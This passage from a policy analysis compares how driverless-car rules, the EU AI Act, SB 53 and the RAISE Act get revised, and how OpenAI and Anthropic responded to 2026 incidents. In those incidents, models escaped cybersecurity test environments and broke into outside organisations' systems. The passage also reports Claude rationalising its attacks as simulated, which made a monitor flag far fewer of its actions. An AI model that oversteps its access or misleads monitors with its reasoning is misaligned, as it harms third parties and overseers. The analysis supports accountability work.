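Other companies kept their cars on the road, and in their case the delay in regulation may have mattered. During the power cut of December 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. The legislature had passed a requirement for a dedicated emergency line in 2024, but it did not take effect until July 2026. An earlier start might have shortened that wait, though a line staffed for normal demand could still fail during a citywide power cut.

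### Whether AI laws require anyone to act

California's legislators and officials chose to revise the state's rules after the crash. Nothing obliged them to, and the new rules do not require them to do so again after the next incident. An AI law could make revision depend less on such choices. To judge whether a law does this, it helps to ask whether it requires anyone to act on the system that failed and whether it requires anyone to reconsider the rule.

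The strongest provisions of the EU's AI Act concern the AI system itself. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform in use. Under Article 73, providers must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, within ten if somebody has died, and within two if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. They must also investigate the incident and take corrective action. Within seven days of the report, the authority must take appropriate measures, which can include a recall if the risk is serious.

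The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date these duties would begin for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for those systems, to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025, but it published only a draft, in September 2025. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

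There is little evidence yet on how well the reporting works. Mumtaz and colleagues found no sign of a formal report in 82.9% of the incidents to which they thought Article 73 would apply. Like their figure for monitoring, this does not measure how often the law was broken, and the public might never see reports sent to authorities.

The powers to change the rules belong to other bodies and work on a slower timetable:

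- **The list of high-risk uses.** Every year, the Commission must assess whether to amend this list, which is in Annex III. It may add a use by itself if the use falls within an area the annex already covers and poses a comparable risk. Harm that has already occurred is one of the criteria, and reports to national authorities can serve as evidence of it. Parliament or the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three.
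- **The banned practices.** The Commission must assess this list every year too, but only legislation can change it.
- **The codes of practice.** These describe how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. The AI Office is supposed to encourage and facilitate revisions "as appropriate".
- **The Act itself.** The Commission must report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, and propose amendments "if necessary".

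The annual assessment of the high-risk list is a real feedback link, because it has a named recipient, a fixed date and a criterion based on reported harm. However, the assessment doesn't have to lead to a change in the list, and it suits only some findings. If a hiring system causes harm although its provider has met every requirement, the requirements themselves would have to change, because hiring is already on the list. For most of them, that means new legislation.

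California's law on the most powerful AI models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires less. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the law's definition, loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. An agent that escaped a test and broke into another company's computers, as happened in 2026, might not qualify unless the incident met another part of the definition.

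The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and, from 1 January 2027, publish an anonymised, aggregated summary every year. This format protects trade secrets but may hide the detail a legislator needs to see which rule was at fault. From the same date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. Its criteria concern advances in technology and accepted standards rather than incidents. The legislature doesn't have to respond to the summary or the recommendation.

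New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that will publish annual reports and can make rules to implement the law. Findings about incidents could lead to new rules more directly than in California because the office can change some requirements itself, but it is not required to act on any finding.

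| Law | Must anyone act on the system? | Must anyone reconsider the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| California's driverless-car rules | The DMV may restrict or suspend a permit | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider must investigate and correct; the authority must take appropriate measures | The Commission must assess the high-risk list every year, but need not change it |
| SB 53 | The state must review the report, but need not act on it | The Department of Technology must review the definitions every year; the legislature need not respond |
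| RAISE Act | No specific duty to act on a report | The state office may make rules, but no incident requires it to |

The US Secretary of Transportation must respond to NTSB recommendations, but none of these laws requires the body that can change a requirement to respond to a particular finding. A legislature may be unwilling to bind itself in this way, but it could still require an agency to publish, for each serious incident, which rule was relevant, whether the rule worked, and why the agency does or does not propose to change it.

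### The case for revising slowly

Public rules take longer to change than software partly because other people have to follow them. Notice gives companies time to comply, and consultation lets outsiders find mistakes. California did both for its driverless truck rules. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the first version would have unintentionally stopped driverless trucks from carrying household cleaning products, because the ban on hazardous materials was too broad. It would also have stopped truck developers from carrying their own staff and business partners as passengers. The DMV corrected both mistakes after receiving comments.

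Consultation also gives companies a chance to weaken a rule. In April 2025 the DMV proposed monthly reports on "disengagements", when a car's automated system switches off or a test driver takes over. It said the reports could reveal challenges the cars face on the road. After companies objected, the DMV dropped the reports, saying they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and asked for reports on system failures instead. The companies had a point, since a cautious driver can make a safe car look bad by taking over often. But the narrower reports leave out times when a driver took over because the system made a poor decision without malfunctioning.

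Another reason for care is that a company that spends several years designing a vehicle needs to know which rules will apply when it is ready. Rules also can't protect anyone if a court strikes them down. Covington notes that federal law may override some of California's design requirements, and that the Teamsters, a union that represents commercial drivers, have vowed legal action. A rule written in the weeks after one crash might also have focused on cars that drag pedestrians and overlooked the more common problem of cars that block fire engines.

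These arguments justify only part of the delay. The three formal comment periods lasted 45, 15 and 15 days, or about two and a half months. Informal consultation on the first draft took about two more months. The DMV also needed time to read the comments and rewrite the text, but most of the 31 months passed without an open consultation.

By 1 July 2026, about two months after the DMV adopted its rules, the state Senate had approved another bill on driverless cars, and it was before an Assembly committee. The California Assembly Communications and Conveyance Committee's *SB 1246* (2026) describes new requirements for remote assistants. In January 2026, a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin.

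A regulator can safely take longer to revise a rule if it can limit the danger quickly. The DMV can now immediately restrict a single company when it finds an imminent hazard, and take longer over a rule for all companies. By contrast, SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but it does not let any state body restrict an AI model's use while the legislature decides whether the law's rules are adequate.

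## AI companies that review themselves and revise their own rules

An AI company can stop a model or rewrite the rules for testing one without waiting for a legislature. Because the same company trains the model, investigates what went wrong and sets the rules for the next test, a finding can become a new rule within weeks. Outsiders may have only the company's own account as evidence that this happened. Under Bovens's definition, such a review is accountability only if someone independent can question the company and judge its answers.

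### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and launched the model because trials with a small share of users had gone well. It had also started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them.

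The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior, already included a rule against sycophancy, but nothing required OpenAI to test for it. OpenAI said it would add such tests, and it changed its criteria for release. Faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch even if OpenAI couldn't measure them precisely and the user trials looked good. Under the new criteria, the testers' unease might have been enough to stop the update.

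OpenAI changed its published rules later, in October 2025, when it added guidance on respecting users' relationships with other people and on responding to signs of delusion or mania. The guidance was part of wider work on mental health, so the withdrawn update was at most one reason for it.

Because the public was using GPT-4o, outsiders could see the fault and check whether it had been fixed. They can't do this when a model misbehaves in a company's internal tests.

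### The testing incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had got out of an isolated test of their hacking abilities and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and had announced it the week before.

Anthropic then began reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and stopped running all of them the same day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs, and by 24 July it had found three incidents in which its model, Claude, gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. The test prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open in an environment run by Irregular, a testing partner.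 Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. The two organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

OpenAI had overlooked earlier signs too. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, which the company published on 26 August 2026, describes how in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the team's observations were. The tests resumed after security staff fixed the faults they knew about, and within days agents had broken into Hugging Face.

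The finding got lost inside a single organisation, much as new managers at the Swedish hospital never saw old investigations. The response in early July was also limited to a repair that closed one route out of the test environment. Nobody asked whether such tests should continue under the same rules.

### What the first search missed

In August, Anthropic was gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when it noticed a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

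Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,400 times as many as in July. An automated scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those more closely. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic had published the results by 10 September.

The first review failed because the AI agent Anthropic used to find runs in which Claude might have had internet access missed some of them. The July report's figure of three therefore included only incidents in the runs the agent had found, but readers could easily have taken it for the total. Waiting for the wider search would have delayed the warning to the organisations already affected. A first report can prevent this misunderstanding without waiting by explaining how the reviewers chose the records and which ones they left out.

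The wider search is more convincing, but finding all four known incidents is weak evidence of how many unknown ones it would catch. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. An outsider could test the search better by planting invented incidents among the transcripts. If it found all of 59 planted examples, Anthropic could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of incidents like them.

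A reviewer can also be too ready to accept the model's own explanation. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the incident it considered most serious, in which Claude kept asserting that it was in a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it could read this reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. The wider search used a different tool and began by looking for traces such as web addresses. But Claude did the second stage, and it could make the same mistake if it read the same reasoning.

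Anthropic had accepted Claude's explanation too. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), arguing that Claude had believed its targets were part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards this belief, and that the company should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said.

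The new conclusion rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted the models midway through the incidents. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, mostly carried on even when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had cited another model's decision to stop by itself as a hopeful sign, but that model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision may have been luck.

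The diagnosis determines what has to change. If an open connection were the only fault, closing it would be enough. A fault in how the model reasons also requires changes to its training and to the tests it must pass before release.

### Repairs, requirements and norms

Both companies made changes at several levels:

| Level | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Moved high-risk internal tests to more strongly isolated environments | Shut down the research model mainly responsible and improved the isolation of test environments |
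| Requirement | Test environments have no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation | Monitors read the reasoning of every model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so whenever it uses tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning |
| Requirement | A monitor alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes outside the permitted scope | Staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false |
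| Norm | Outside partners must accept Anthropic's terms before they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards | Clearer rules set out when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart |
| Norm | Test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system the models run in | The largest planned reinforcement learning run waits until there is more evidence that the models are aligned |

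In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic set out terms for testing partners that turn a finding into a requirement. The old prompts stated that Claude had no internet access. Prompts should now give an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet". If somebody leaves a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the old statement would be false and would give the model a reason to think that real systems are simulated.

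Partners should also confirm that every task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for answers outside the permitted area. OpenAI's review supports this. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the intrusion. OpenAI is now also training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

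It is less clear how binding the terms are. On 31 August Anthropic called them "best practices" that it had asked partners to commit to, but in its September assessment it described them as requirements that partners "must meet". The August list sets no penalty for a partner that falls short.

Outside partners had resumed testing by 31 August, at most 39 days after the halt. That was enough time to write new rules, but probably not enough to show from test runs that they worked. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000. By the 3/*n* rule, Anthropic would need about 141,000 runs without an incident, as many as it reviewed in July, to be 95% confident that the new rate is lower. Checking the internet connection before each test provides more direct evidence, but OpenAI's models got out of their test environment even though OpenAI had also tested it beforehand.

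Most of the companies' other evidence comes from the incidents themselves. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it improved that monitoring using what it learned from the investigation. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors, built after its own incidents, reliably catch the behaviour seen in them. As with the revised speed limits on the simulated motorway, results on old cases probably overstate how well a new rule will handle future cases.

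Anthropic also tested its newer models in a simulated hacking exercise based on the incidents. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. The rates in ordinary use are probably much lower, because an automated tester was trying to provoke such actions. The models were also right when they concluded that the exercise was a simulation. Still, Mythos 5.1's rate is high enough that Anthropic cannot rely on better training alone.

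OpenAI and Anthropic had both revised their rules before the summer, but the revisions did not cover the tests that went wrong. On 20 July, the day before its disclosure about Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The paper describes how the company paused internal access to a model after failures that its existing tests had missed, then built new tests from those failures. But OpenAI had left the resulting safeguards off during the hacking evaluation to measure what the models could do without them. In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to improve security, but it later admitted that it had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

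### The case for self-revision

The companies have a good argument that nobody else could have changed these rules so quickly. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, with no regulator involved. California took almost 31 months to revise its rules after the Cruise crash. The comparison favors the companies, since a state has to consult the people its rules will bind, but it does show that they gain speed by controlling both the review and the norm.

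Companies can also hold back their own work until it passes a review. Anthropic did this in April 2026, before any of the disclosures, though no law required it. For about a month, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Flagged environments could return only after somebody had fixed them, and each fixed environment had to pass a new review before the next training run.

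An internal review can also uncover decisions that outsiders would probably never hear about. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early training tasks meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. It chose the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable. The September assessment calls leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

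Anthropic writes that it won't accept this sort of compromise in more powerful models. This changes the norm, but Anthropic doesn't specify how much weight usability may have relative to alignment, so an outsider could not tell whether a later decision broke the new norm.

OpenAI's new rule on disclosure has a similar weakness. On 16 September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had revealed six more cases of misbehaviour by its models, the earliest from the previous October. OpenAI also set itself deadlines of six business days to publish cases that are ready for disclosure and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases will take longer.

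OpenAI decides which group a case belongs to. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident but is overruled can appeal only to senior leadership. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has met a deadline unless they know when it classified the case. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards, and hoped its approach would inform future standards and regulations.

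A more basic problem is that precautions can slow a company down. OpenAI reports that its pauses and security work significantly delayed its research. A competitor that skips such precautions gains time, and a company that writes its own rules can relax them when it starts to fall behind. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It distinguishes one company's decision to put safety before speed from industry-wide coordination, which it thinks outsiders should be able to verify.

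### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an evaluator can examine those procedures only from inside the company.

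In September 2026 the heads of both companies promised to let evaluators in. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive information.

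METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

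This improves on some earlier arrangements. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. Readers of the November report at least know that evidence is missing. But they can't check the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion, and a regulator or another developer may not learn enough to improve its own rules.

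OpenAI announced its programme a month after Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each has a limited task:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it explains that they will look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly describe the conditions and limits of this work.
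- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It wants to know how well they detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's earlier principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. A delay makes sense when a finding would show attackers a weakness that is still open, but less sense when the finding is about a bad rule, since publishing that would not help anybody break in.

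Critics think the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

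That last condition could discourage the people a reviewer most needs to hear from. An employee who saw early signs of trouble, as one team did in May, might not want the company to know they had spoken to a reviewer. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

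Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the whole approach. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

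Gyges is right about authority. Bank supervisors work for a regulator that can order changes, and a bank can't end their access when it dislikes a finding. METR can publish a criticism, but Anthropic decides whether to act on it. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks for the investigation of its four incidents. The two sides can extend that period only if both agree, although Anthropic says METR will have as much time as it needs.

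Such evaluators can still be useful. Preparing files for METR to review led Anthropic to find the fourth incident and exposed a gap before METR had read them. An outside test of OpenAI's internal monitoring also found gaps, and OpenAI then extended the monitoring to cover more of its work.

### The European Commission's questions

Unlike an evaluator, the European Commission can fine the companies. It was already discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic by the beginning of August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office had sent both companies formal requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI,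 Anthropic* (2026), summarising the Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

OpenAI and Anthropic had published unusually long reports, but the AI Office, a regulator with a legal duty to check them, still needed more information. This is some evidence against relying on the companies' own accounts. It doesn't show that the reports were misleading, since the AI Office may have needed details that the companies had good reason not to make public.

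The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could begin that month and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported a dispute over whether the AI Act applies. The Act exempts some research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. That argument is harder to defend where a company was also selling the model it tested. If the exemption does apply, the Commission could act under the AI Act when a released model breaks into another company's systems, but not when an unreleased model does the same during a test. Companies would then set their own rules for those tests.
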